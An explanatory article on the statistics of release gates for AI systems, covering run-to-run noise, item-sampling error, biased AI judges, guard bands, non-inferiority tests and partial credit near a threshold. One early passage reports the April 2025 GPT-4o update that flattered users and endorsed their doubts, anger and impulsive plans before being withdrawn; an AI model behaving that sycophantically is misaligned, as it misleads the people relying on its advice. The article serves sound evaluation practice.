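# Tolerance bands for noisy thresholds in release and deployment gates

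## How a release gate uses a noisy score

A release gate is a rule that lets a team release or deploy an AI system only if its evaluation results meet stated conditions. The evaluation is a set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers, and the usual condition is a threshold, the score that separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. The practice comes from software engineering, where new code has to pass automated tests before it joins the product. A course from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, teaches a similar practice for coding agents. A team collects 20 to 50 real tasks, reruns them whenever someone changes its coding agent's instructions, and merges the change only if the agent meets a minimum pass rate.

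Systems built on language models often give different results when the same test runs twice, which is unusual for ordinary software. An assistant whose quality is near the threshold can therefore pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday without having changed. One response is a tolerance band, a zone around the threshold in which a score counts as neither a plain pass nor a plain fail. A sensible choice of band depends on why the score varies and which mistakes the gate's owner most wants to avoid.

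### A decision to ship

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, in April 2025. Staff ran test sets on mathematics, coding and chat, along with safety evaluations that could block a launch. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it. Results on the test sets were generally good and the trial users liked the update, but some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and the company concluded that launching it was "the wrong call".

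None of the evaluations used for deployment tracked this kind of flattery, so running them ten more times would very likely have produced ten more good results. A tolerance band around a threshold can't fix that, because it is meant for evaluations that measure the right thing but whose scores vary from run to run.

Barking Iguana's *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate*, a worked scenario on a software blog, describes a team whose support assistant answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns. The team wants to use the assistant's score on 400 example questions with accepted answers to decide whether a rewritten prompt or a newer model goes live. However, the score differs between two runs of the same version.

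Suppose a team tests a similar assistant on 400 questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and the gate's threshold is 90% correct. When the team reruns the unchanged assistant on the same questions, its scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. The team must now decide whether to ship a new version that scores 89.5%, two correct answers short of the threshold.

### Why an unchanged system gets different scores

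A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word fragment, then drawing one at random using those probabilities. One different draw early in an answer can change the rest of it, and on a long task the effect can be large. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a comparison from her own work in which one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, mostly because it led by 0.300 on one task. When she ran everything three more times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two configurations tied on that one task.

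Scores can still vary between runs when the temperature is set to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable fragment. Computers round as they add, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a typical server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, changes the order of the additions. The server would repeat itself exactly if it received the same traffic, but to any one user the result looks random. When two continuations are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature 0 on a benchmark of software repairs.

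The marking can vary too. When a good answer can be worded in many ways, teams often use a second model as a judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two such judges compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. That figure probably overstates the problem for an ordinary gate, since Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality. He also shuffled which answer came first, so some verdicts may have changed because of the order.

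The last source of noise is the infrastructure that runs the test. It matters most for agents, which install software and run programs as they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six allowances of computing resources. The most generous setting scored 6 points higher than the strictest. Part of the gap came from brief spikes in memory use that crashed tasks and had little to do with the model's ability. The rest came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory. Anthropic also noticed pass rates drifting with the time of day but had not measured this formally.

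### The part of the error that reruns cannot show

The 1.0 point in the running example covers only some of the uncertainty. The threshold presumably applies to how well the assistant answers customers' questions in general, and the 400 questions on the test are a sample of those. The quantity of interest is the true score, which is the average the assistant would get over unlimited runs and unlimited questions of the intended kind, without systematic error.

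Suppose the true score is 90%. A freshly drawn question, answered once, comes out right with probability 0.9, and a right-or-wrong result of that kind has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Averaging over 400 independent questions divides the variance by 400, and the square root gives the total standard error of one run:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this total with a standard identity, the law of total variance. One part is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. The other comes from questions differing in difficulty, and it produces the item-sampling error, which arises because the test holds only some of the questions that the team could have asked. The squares add, so in the running example

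1.5² = 1.0² + (item-sampling error)²,

which makes the item-sampling error √1.25, or about 1.1 points. It is slightly larger than the spread that the team can see.

Suppose the assistant always gets 328 of the 400 questions right, always gets 8 wrong, and answers each of the other 64 correctly half the time. Its average is 360 correct, or 90%. Only the results on the 64 uncertain questions change between reruns. Like 64 coin flips, they have a standard deviation of 4, which is 1.0 point on this test. Now suppose the team draws another 400 questions from the same source and happens to get 324 that the assistant always gets right, 12 that it always gets wrong, and 64 uncertain ones. The average falls to 89%, but the spread between reruns is the same, so the team can't tell from it that the new test is harder.

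Rerunning a fixed test never reveals item-sampling error, and averaging the runs doesn't reduce it. Averaging twenty-five runs would cut the run-to-run error from 1.0 to 0.2, but the total error would still be about 1.1. Wang marks the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench as incorrect because they account only for variation between runs.

The omission is harmless in a few situations. If the questions on the test are the only ones that matter, as in a driving theory test with a published question list, the score doesn't need to generalise to other questions. If the gate compares the candidate with the incumbent (the version now in use) on the same questions, much of the item-sampling error cancels because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, but this doesn't happen when the gate compares the candidate's score with a fixed threshold such as 90%.

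### Errors that repeat and errors that drift

Both components so far are random errors. They raise the score on some occasions and lower it on others, and they shrink as the team adds the right kind of runs or questions. A systematic error pushes the score in the same direction in every run. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 AI judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that were highly repeatable, with test-retest agreement above 0.95, but clearly biased. When each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and about 63% with Gemini, compared with the 50% expected from a judge with no position bias.

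Consistent bias in a judge is worse for a gate than random error. If a lenient judge adds two points to every run, an assistant with a true score of 88% will average 90% no matter how many times the team repeats the test, and the closely grouped results will look reassuring. A band calculated from past variation cannot account for the two points, because they are the same in every run. Sometimes a team can turn bias into random error. For example, if a judge favors answers in one position, shuffling their order makes that preference affect scores at random, so averaging can reduce its effect.

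Calculating a band from past scores also assumes that the noise is stationary, meaning that its average and spread stay the same over time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes this as assuming that repeated queries under identical conditions are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The assumption nearly holds for random draws from a fixed model, on fixed hardware and with a fixed judge. In that case, the spread measured in March is a fair estimate of the spread in June.

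March's results may be no guide after the judge is replaced. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave the same pairs of answers to successive versions of a judge. On one dataset, moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised agreement with the reference verdicts from 46% to 62%, so a substantial share of the verdicts must have changed even though the answers were the same. By contrast, moving between neighbouring releases of another model family, MiniMax, made no statistically detectable difference. A model can also change without any action by the gate's owner. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports tracking GPT models on one fixed prediction task for 18 months, during which a change on the provider's side shifted the measured error sharply within a single day.

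### Tolerance is a decision, the noise band a measurement

The noise band and the tolerance are both expressed in points and are easy to confuse. The noise band is the range of scores that repeated tests of an unchanged system would produce, and the team finds it by measuring. In the running example, it is roughly 88% to 92% if it extends two standard deviations either way. The tolerance is the real drop in quality that the gate's owner has decided to accept, perhaps in return for faster or cheaper answers. Rerunning the test can't determine the tolerance, which the owner might set at half a point or zero.

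Written gates often use one number both to allow for noise and to set the largest acceptable loss. In the Barking Iguana scenario, the team runs an unchanged system five times, sees one of its metrics vary by 1.5 points, and sets the band at 1.5 points below the incumbent. A candidate inside the band gets a second run, and if that also lands inside, it ships with a note in the release record. A change that really lowers the metric by one point will probably land in the band both times and ship, although nobody ever decided that losing a point was acceptable. If the team later halves the noise by averaging more runs, it also halves the loss it will accept, and a noisier test would increase that loss, again without anyone choosing to.

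A limit on how bad a build may be can also be mistaken for an allowance for noise. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that holds a narrow miss for human review and rejects a build outright if it falls below a critical line, for instance 70% of the target. With a 90% threshold, that line would be 63%, lower than any rerun of an unchanged assistant would score. The line is a legitimate judgment about how bad is too bad, but it isn't based on how much scores vary between runs.

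Jarmak has the team write down, before any results arrive, the smallest difference that would change its decision, and measure the local run-to-run spread separately. If the evaluation cannot resolve a difference of that size, it should return no verdict. With a tolerance of half a point and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0, a single run of the 400 questions cannot resolve the difference, so it should return no verdict.

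### Two mistakes and two uses of a band

A gate makes a false release when it lets through an unacceptable system and a false block when it stops an acceptable one. With a plain 90% threshold and one run on freshly drawn questions, an assistant with a true score of 89% passes about 29% of the time, and one with a true score of 91% fails about 21% of the time.

A stricter gate releases fewer flawed candidates but rejects more good ones. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models tests that each pass a flawed candidate 30% of the time and fail a good one 5% of the time. If candidates must pass all eight independent tests, 99% of those released are good, even when flawed candidates outnumber good ones a hundred to one before testing, but the gate rejects a third of the good candidates. How strict the gate must be depends heavily on the proportion of flawed candidates. At a hundred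 to one, the 99% target requires the gate to pass flawed candidates at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it passes good ones.

The consequences of each mistake depend on the product. In the support-assistant scenario, a false release meant the assistant invented contract prices until a customer noticed three days later, while a false block means another forty-minute run and some irritation. The irritation matters because staff who see too many false blocks start overriding the gate. People ask general chatbots for deeply personal advice, as OpenAI acknowledged after its rollback, and a false release there can do harm that a later rollback can't undo. The consequences can also differ within one product. For example, Barking Iguana allows a tolerance band for most metrics but not for harmful content.

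Whether a band should sit below or above the threshold depends on which error would do more harm. An owner who is mainly worried about false blocks can give a score just below the threshold a pass, partial credit or a second look. An owner who is mainly worried about false releases can require a score clearly above the threshold, and the margin is then called a guard band. The table shows the running example with its passing score moved 1.5 points, or one total standard error, in each direction.

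| Passing score | False release of an assistant with true score 89% | False block of an assistant with true score 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 88.5% (forgiving) | about 66% | about 4% |
| 90% (plain threshold) | about 29% | about 21% |
| 91.5% (guard band) | about 6% | about 59% |

Moving the line makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. To make both rarer, the team needs a more precise score. More reruns alone will not help much, because 1.1 of the 1.5 points come from the choice of questions.

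## Deriving a band from past scores and placing it around the threshold

To find out how much its scores vary, a team reruns an unchanged assistant and keeps the results. Suppose five runs of the 400 questions in the running example give 354, 359, 361, 361 and 365 correct answers. As percentages these are 88.5, 89.75, 90.25, 90.25 and 91.25, with a mean of 90. The team subtracts the mean from each score, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 4.0. It then divides by 4, one fewer than the number of runs, and takes the square root. The result is the sample standard deviation, s, which here comes to 1.0 point. (Dividing by 5 would give too small a figure on average, because the five scores lie closer to their own mean than to the assistant's long-run average.)

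The noise band is the mean plus or minus a multiple of s. Scores from repeated runs often roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Section 9. Reference Tables* (2019), from the US measurement agency NIST, shows that 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean and 95% lies within 1.960. Using 1.960 gives the band of roughly 88 to 92 described earlier. That band would be correct if the team knew the assistant's long-run average and standard deviation exactly, but five runs give only rough estimates of both.

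### The cost of few runs

If the scores are normal, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of runs, s is their sample standard deviation, and σ is the true run-to-run standard deviation. With five runs, that quantity lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of samples. Solving for σ gives a 95% interval from 0.60s to 2.87s, so the true figure behind the team's 1.0 could plausibly be 0.6 or 2.8. Twenty runs narrow the interval to between 0.76s and 1.46s, and fifty to between 0.84s and 1.25s.

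Underestimating σ does the most damage, because the team then mistakes ordinary noise for a real change. If the true σ is 1.0, about one in six sets of five runs will give an s below 0.6. A band of 1.96s either side of the mean would then extend at most 1.2 points each way, and roughly a quarter of later runs of the unchanged assistant would fall outside it.

A prediction interval allows for this uncertainty. For the next single run it is

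mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

The multiplier t replaces 1.96. It comes from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution to account for s being an estimate. The square root accounts for the error in the mean. With five runs, t is 2.78 and its product with the square root is about 3.0, so the band in the running example is 87 to 93. With twenty runs, the product is about 2.1. The product can't fall below 1.96, so going from five runs to twenty removes most of the avoidable width.

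### Confidence, prediction and tolerance intervals

Statistical software offers several intervals that look alike in a report but answer different questions. The table gives their half-widths as multiples of s.

| Interval | What it should contain | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | The assistant's long-run average | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
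| 95% prediction interval | The score of the next run | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.96 |
| 95%/95% statistical tolerance interval | At least 95% of all future runs, with 95% confidence | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.96 |

The confidence interval is the wrong interval for a noise band because it shrinks towards zero width as the team adds runs, while the scores keep varying as much as before. After twenty runs, it would contain only about a third of the assistant's future scores.

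The choice between the other two depends on how long the team means to keep the band. A prediction interval suits a single comparison. If the team computes a band once and uses it every week for a year, an unluckily small s will cause false alarms all year. The statistical tolerance interval guards against that, but it is much wider when there are few runs. GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists a multiplier of 9.9 for three runs and 37.7 for two. In the running example, the multiplier for two runs would give a band of nearly 38 points either side, because two runs are nearly useless for estimating how much scores vary.

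Inspectors of manufactured goods use "tolerance interval" differently, to mean the range of true values that a specification permits. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), warns readers about the conflicting meanings.

All these formulas assume independent runs and stationary noise. Five runs on one quiet afternoon may share the same server conditions, in which case their s will underestimate the noise on a busy Monday.

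### A system exactly at the threshold

A noise band surrounds one system's average score, but the average scores of candidates at a gate are unknown. The useful calculation therefore starts from the threshold and gives how often a system with a given true score would pass.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that the 400 questions are the only ones that matter, so that run-to-run noise is the whole error. Write the score of one run as μ + σZ, where μ is the true score and Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a threshold T, the system passes when μ + σZ ≥ T, which happens with probability

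P(pass) = P(Z ≥ (T − μ)/σ) = Φ((μ − T)/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. When the true score equals the threshold, μ − T is zero and the probability is Φ(0), or one half, whatever the value of σ. Averaging a hundred runs shrinks σ by a factor of ten and leaves the answer at one half. (On a real test it is slightly higher, since a score of exactly 90% passes. With the 64 uncertain questions described earlier, the assistant gets exactly 360 right in about 10% of runs, so it passes about 55% of the time.)

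*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves the same result for a common manufacturing gate. Factories often approve a production process if its capability index is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the average output to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations of the output, and engineers typically estimate it from 20 to 50 measured parts. As the sample grows, the distribution of the estimate approaches a normal distribution centred on the true index, so a process whose true index is exactly 1.33 passes with a probability that tends to one half.

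More data does help systems that are merely close to the threshold. The width of the zone of unstable verdicts is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it. In the running example, a single run has more than a 20% chance of giving the wrong verdict when the true score is between about 89.2 and 90.8. Averaging four runs shrinks the zone to between 89.6 and 90.4.

How much this matters depends on how many candidates fall in the zone. Jiang and Yang took 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each with 32 measurements, and resampled every set 5,000 times to see how often the verdict reversed. The verdict almost never reversed for at least half of the dimensions, but it reversed more than a fifth of the time for 7.8% of them. A release gate could have a higher share of borderline cases if developers stop improving a system once it reaches 90%.

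The capability index uses the smaller of two distances, and the theorem does not cover the case where they are exactly equal. The limit then need not be one half. A gate that uses the lowest of several category scores behaves similarly. If an assistant is exactly at the threshold in two categories with independent errors, it passes both only a quarter of the time.

### Guard bands in measurement standards

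Inspectors have long had to decide whether a part is within its limits with imperfect instruments. The OIML guide JCGM 106 calls a plain cutoff "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the buyer share the consequences of wrong decisions. Near the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%, so the two parties usually agree on a maximum measurement uncertainty beforehand. In one example from the guide, an inspector may use the plain cutoff for a measuring instrument only if twice the standard uncertainty of the check is no more than a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed to have. The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the measurement error from all sources together. A release gate could adopt a similar rule and return no verdict when its test is too noisy.

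The alternative is to move the passing score by a guard band. "Guarded acceptance" puts the passing score inside the permitted range, and "guarded rejection" puts it outside, so that an item fails only on clear evidence. In the guide's example of guarded rejection, the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h before they issue a ticket. If their radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%, they should issue one only at 107 km/h or more.

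Another of the guide's examples follows almost the same steps a release team would take. A laboratory screens livestock for a banned steroid, with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. It measures ten samples of known concentration near the threshold and finds a standard deviation of 0.20. For ten measurements and one-sided 95% confidence, the t multiplier is 1.83, so the guard band is 1.83 × 0.20 = 0.37, and the laboratory treats readings of 2.37 or more as suspect. The calculation omits the factor √(1 + 1/n) because the band starts from a chosen threshold, not an estimated mean.

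Older editions of ISO 14253-1, the international standard for checking the dimensions of parts, set the usual guard band at two standard uncertainties, which limits the risk of accepting a bad part to 2.3% when the reading is exactly at the passing score. The 2017 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) reproduces unchanged, calls for a 95% probability that the part conforms. When the permitted range is wide compared with the uncertainty, only one tail of the bell curve can cause an error, so 1.65 standard uncertainties are enough. The old rule therefore rejected more good parts than was necessary to keep the risk at 5%.

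The standard also counts uncertainty against whoever is trying to prove something. A supplier must show that a part is inside the limits by a clear margin, and a customer who wants to return it must show that it is clearly outside. Neither can prove their case in the "uncertainty zone" between the two. A reseller with a part in this zone can't prove to the buyer that it is good or to the manufacturer that it is bad. For an AI release, the corresponding question is whether the developer must prove that the system is acceptable or a reviewer must prove that it isn't.

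The OIML guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected every recognisable significant systematic error, so a guard band does not protect against a judge that scores too leniently. The guide also treats the threshold as fixed, but Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, point out that people often choose a threshold empirically, which adds uncertainty that the guide leaves out. If a team picked 90% because the incumbent once scored 90%, the threshold would include that run's error.

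### A forgiving limit and a strict one

With a threshold of 90 and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0, a guard band of 1.645 standard deviations puts the strict limit at 91.6. The same distance below the threshold gives a forgiving limit of 88.4. The table shows how often systems pass each limit in a single run, still counting only run noise.

| True score | Forgiving limit, 88.4 | Plain threshold, 90 | Strict limit, 91.6 |
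|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 36% | 2% | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 92% | more than 99.9% | 98% | 64% |

Under the strict limit, an assistant whose true score is two points above the threshold still fails about a third of the time. To pass in 95% of runs, it would need a true score of about 93.3, which is above the threshold by twice the guard band. The forgiving limit passes an assistant whose true score is two points below the threshold about a third of the time.

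These limits apply when the team knows the standard deviation. If it estimates the standard deviation as 1.0 from only five runs, the t multiplier is 2.13 and the strict limit rises to 92.1. With twenty runs, the multiplier is 1.73 and the limit is 91.7.

How far to move the limit depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, use a standard result from decision theory: approve when the probability that the item is unacceptable is no more than

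cost of a false block / (cost of a false release + cost of a false block).

If a false release is 19 times as bad as a false block, the ratio is 1/20, or 5%, which gives the strict limit of 91.6. If the two are equally bad, the ratio is 1/2 and the plain threshold is right. The forgiving limit of 88.4 makes sense only if a false block is 19 times as bad as a false release. A team that routinely uses this limit to allow for noise is acting as if it believed that, even if no one on the team does.

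The rule uses the probability that this candidate is unacceptable, which depends on what the team knew before the test. ISO 14253-1 deliberately ignores such knowledge, while the OIML guide shows how to include it. Suppose earlier candidates had true scores that averaged 92 with a standard deviation of 1. A new candidate from the same team that scores 90 then has a 92% chance of being acceptable, since the low score is probably bad luck. If the earlier true scores had averaged 88 instead, the chance would be only 8%.

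All the limits so far ignore item-sampling error. If the threshold concerns customers' questions in general, the right standard deviation is the total error of 1.5 points, and the strict limit becomes

90 + 1.645 × 1.5 = 92.5,

or 370 correct answers out of 400. A true 92 now passes only about 38% of the time. Keeping the limit at 91.6 would look less wasteful, but an assistant with a true score of 90 would then pass about 14% of the time, nearly three times the intended rate. Testing on 1,600 questions would halve the total error and bring the strict limit down to 91.2.

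### Three rules for replacing an incumbent

Many gates ask whether a candidate is worse than the incumbent, with no fixed score to reach. The forgiving and strict limits both have counterparts there, and it is easy to choose the forgiving one by mistake. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set out three rules. Let D be the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's, let D̂ be the measured difference with standard error σ, and let ε be the tolerance. With z = 1.645, the rules are:

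- Point estimate: release if D̂ ≥ −ε.
- No detected harm: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε.
- Non-inferiority: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only when the data show convincingly that it is worse than the tolerance allows. A team follows this rule whenever it ships because a drop was "not statistically significant". Under the non-inferiority test, a candidate passes only when the data show convincingly that it is not worse than the tolerance allows. When the evidence is weak, the no-detected-harm rule therefore lets the candidate through, while the non-inferiority test keeps the incumbent.

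Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which the update is clearly harmful, with a true difference of −0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the update ships if the measured difference is at least −0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.2145. Measured differences centre on −0.20, so this happens with probability 0.558. Under the non-inferiority test, the measured difference must be at least −0.05 + 0.1645 = +0.1145, which happens with probability 0.00083. The same model gives a probability of about 0.067 for the point-estimate rule, which makes no allowance for noise. In this case, the no-detected-harm rule's allowance makes shipping the harmful update about eight times as likely.

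A noisier test makes the no-detected-harm rule more likely to pass the update, even though the update falls short of the tolerance by 0.15. The chance of passing is Φ(1.645 − 0.15/σ). As σ grows, 0.15/σ shrinks and the chance rises towards 95%. Under the non-inferiority test, the chance is Φ(−1.645 − 0.15/σ), which stays below 5% for any σ.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
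|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, a developer can therefore make a doubtful update more likely to pass by testing it on fewer questions, which widens the error bars. A non-inferiority test gives the developer a reason to collect more data, because a good update needs a precise measurement to pass.

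The rules also differ when a gate checks several categories of question, which Zhang and colleagues call slices. Testing for harm in 32 categories normally requires stronger evidence in each one, to avoid false alarms. This raises z, which makes a harmful release more likely under the no-detected-harm rule. A non-inferiority test that a candidate must pass in every category needs no such correction. An unacceptable candidate is too weak in at least one category, and it passes the test there at most 5% of the time. Having to pass in the other 31 as well can only lower its chance of release.

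This protection also makes good candidates less likely to pass. A candidate with a 64% chance of passing each of two independent categories has only a 41% chance of passing both.

Trying many candidates does need a correction. If a team tests twenty candidates that each sit at the edge of the tolerance, and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a 5% test. Zhang and colleagues describe two remedies. The team can divide the 5% among the candidates, or fix their order in advance, test each at 5% and stop at the first failure. In either case, it must choose the candidates using separate development data. If none passes, the incumbent stays in service, and the team may not adjust a failed candidate and retest it on the same questions.

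The 5% limits how often the whole procedure releases an unacceptable candidate. It doesn't mean that 95% of the released candidates are good, because that share also depends on how many of the submitted candidates are flawed, as in Pollanen's model.

### Testing both versions on the same questions

A comparison involves two noisy scores, so its error can be larger than that of either score alone. If the team tests the incumbent on one set of 400 questions and the candidate on another, each score has a total error of 1.5 points and the difference has an error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. A team can do better by giving both versions the same questions. The general formula, which Zhang and colleagues use, is

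Var(candidate − incumbent) = Var(candidate) + Var(incumbent) − 2 Cov(candidate, incumbent).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two versions tend to score low on the same questions, and subtracting it cancels much of the item-sampling error.

Using the same questions for both versions reduces the noise because a question that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Suppose the verdicts differ on 40 of the 400 questions. If the two versions are equally good, each of those 40 is like a coin flip that gives one point to one version or the other, so the difference in correct answers has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3. That is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for separate question sets.

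Rerunning reduces the error of the paired comparison more than that of a comparison on separate question sets. Two runs of the unchanged assistant disagree on about 32 questions, half of the 64 uncertain ones, so most of the error left in the paired comparison is run noise, which averaging reduces. If the team runs both versions five times and averages the scores, the error of the paired comparison falls to about 0.9 points. With five runs of each version on separate question sets, the error would still be 1.7 points.

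With a tolerance of half a point, the candidate must therefore beat the incumbent by this much to pass a non-inferiority test:

| Comparison | Standard error | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one run each | 2.1 | 3.0 points |
| Same questions, one run each | 1.6 | 2.1 points |
| Same questions, five runs each | 0.9 | 1.1 points |

Even the best of these gates will usually block a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. To approve such a candidate 95% of the time, the team would need a standard error of about 0.15 points, since the half-point tolerance has to be twice the margin of 1.645 standard errors. Few teams can reach that standard error with 400 questions. They can write more questions, allow a larger real loss, or accept that the gate will approve only clear improvements.

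### A gate that can return "unknown"

Continuous integration is the automatic testing of every code change. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a version for machine learning that makes the allowance for noise explicit. The user writes a condition such as "n − o > 0.02 +/- 0.01", where n is the new model's accuracy and o is the old model's. The number after the plus-or-minus sign is the error tolerance, the largest gap the user will accept between the measured value and the true one. It describes the precision of the measurement, unlike the tolerance ε in the release rules above, which is an acceptable loss of quality. The user also states a reliability, such as 0.9999, which is the probability that the measured value is within the error tolerance of the true one.

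From these settings the system works out how many labelled examples the test needs. To measure one accuracy to within ε with a failure probability of δ, it starts from the formula

number of examples = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error tolerance of one point and a reliability of 0.9999, the formula requires more than 46,000 questions. With only 400 questions and the same reliability, it gives a tolerance of 10.7 points. The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1. A normal approximation using the total error of 1.5 would give 5.6 points. This figure is smaller because the approximation uses the actual spread of the scores, but it doesn't carry the same guarantee.

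Pairing also reduces the number of examples needed here. If the old and new models differ in no more than 10% of their predictions, the difference in accuracy has a small variance, so Renggli and colleagues can use a tighter inequality. For 32 successive models, with the results kept from the developers, they need 29,000 examples, about a tenth of what the basic method needs. People have to label only the examples on which the two models disagree, about 2,200 for each new model, since the others can't change the comparison. This labelling shortcut suits classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. Two chat assistants will word nearly every reply differently, so someone has to mark the replies before the team can tell where the versions disagree.

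Showing developers the results further increases the number of test examples needed, because each pass or fail reveals something about the test questions and developers may fit the next model to it. After 32 results there are 2³² possible pass/fail histories, and the system has to be reliable across all of them. Measuring a single accuracy to within one point then takes 157,000 examples, compared with 63,000 if the developers never see the results. Once a test set has been used for its planned number of models, the system signals that a new one is needed.

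The measured value can still be too close to the threshold for a decision. Renggli and colleagues illustrate this with the condition "x < 0.1 +/- 0.01". The condition is true if the measurement is below 0.09 and false if it is above 0.11. Anything in between evaluates to "unknown", since the true value could lie on either side of 0.1.

The system has to accept or reject each model, so the user chooses in advance how it should treat an unknown. In "fp-free" mode (free of false positives), the system treats an unknown as false and rejects the model. In "fn-free" mode (free of false negatives), it treats an unknown as true and accepts the model. Renggli and colleagues recommend fp-free for a product whose quality must never drop from one version to the next. For a basic floor that catches obviously broken models, they found that most users wanted fn-free.

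In the running example, with run noise only and an error tolerance of 1.6 points, the result for the new version that scored 89.5% is unknown. In fp-free mode the gate rejects it, as it would with the strict limit of 91.6, and in fn-free mode the gate ships it, as it would with the forgiving limit of 88.4. An fn-free gate can therefore let through a model that is worse than the gate's condition suggests. A score just above 88.4 may be 1.6 points too high, so the true score could be as low as 86.8 even when the measurement meets the user's error tolerance.

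## Partial credit and intermediate verdicts

A gate that returns "unknown" for every score between 88.4 and 91.6 treats 88.5 and 91.5 alike. Partial credit preserves the difference by giving each score near the threshold a value between 0 and 1. The gate averages these values across several evaluations before it decides. An intermediate verdict such as "hold" instead sends a borderline candidate for more testing or human review.

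### Two formulas for credit

The simpler formula is a linear ramp. Credit is 0 at two standard deviations below the threshold, 1 at the threshold, and rises in a straight line between them. For a score s, a threshold T and a run-to-run standard deviation σ,

credit = 1 − (T − s) / (2σ),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. In the running example the ramp starts at 88. A score of 89 earns 0.50, and the new version that scored 89.5 earns 0.75.

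The second formula gives the probability that the true score clears the threshold. Suppose again that run noise is the whole error, so that s = μ + σZ, where μ is the true score. The formula also needs an assumption about what the team believed before the test. The usual choice is a flat prior, which treats every true score as equally likely in advance. After the test, μ then has a normal distribution centred on s with standard deviation σ, and

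credit = P(μ ≥ T) = Φ((s − T)/σ).

A score of 89 is one standard deviation short, so it earns Φ(−1), or 0.16. The table gives both kinds of credit, and the last two columns are for a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Score | Ramp, σ = 1 | Probability, σ = 1 | Ramp, σ = 2 | Probability, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 89 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
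| 91 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 92 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.84 |

A flat prior leaves out the team's track record. It gives a candidate that scores 89 a 16% chance of being acceptable. With the two track records used earlier, that chance would be 76% if past candidates' true scores averaged 92, or 2% if they averaged 88.

The scores needed to reach a given average credit depend on the formula. Suppose a gate requires a mean credit of 0.8 over five evaluations, each with a threshold of 90 and a standard deviation of 1.0. A candidate that scores 89.6 on all five passes under the ramp formula but would need about 90.8 on each under the probability formula.

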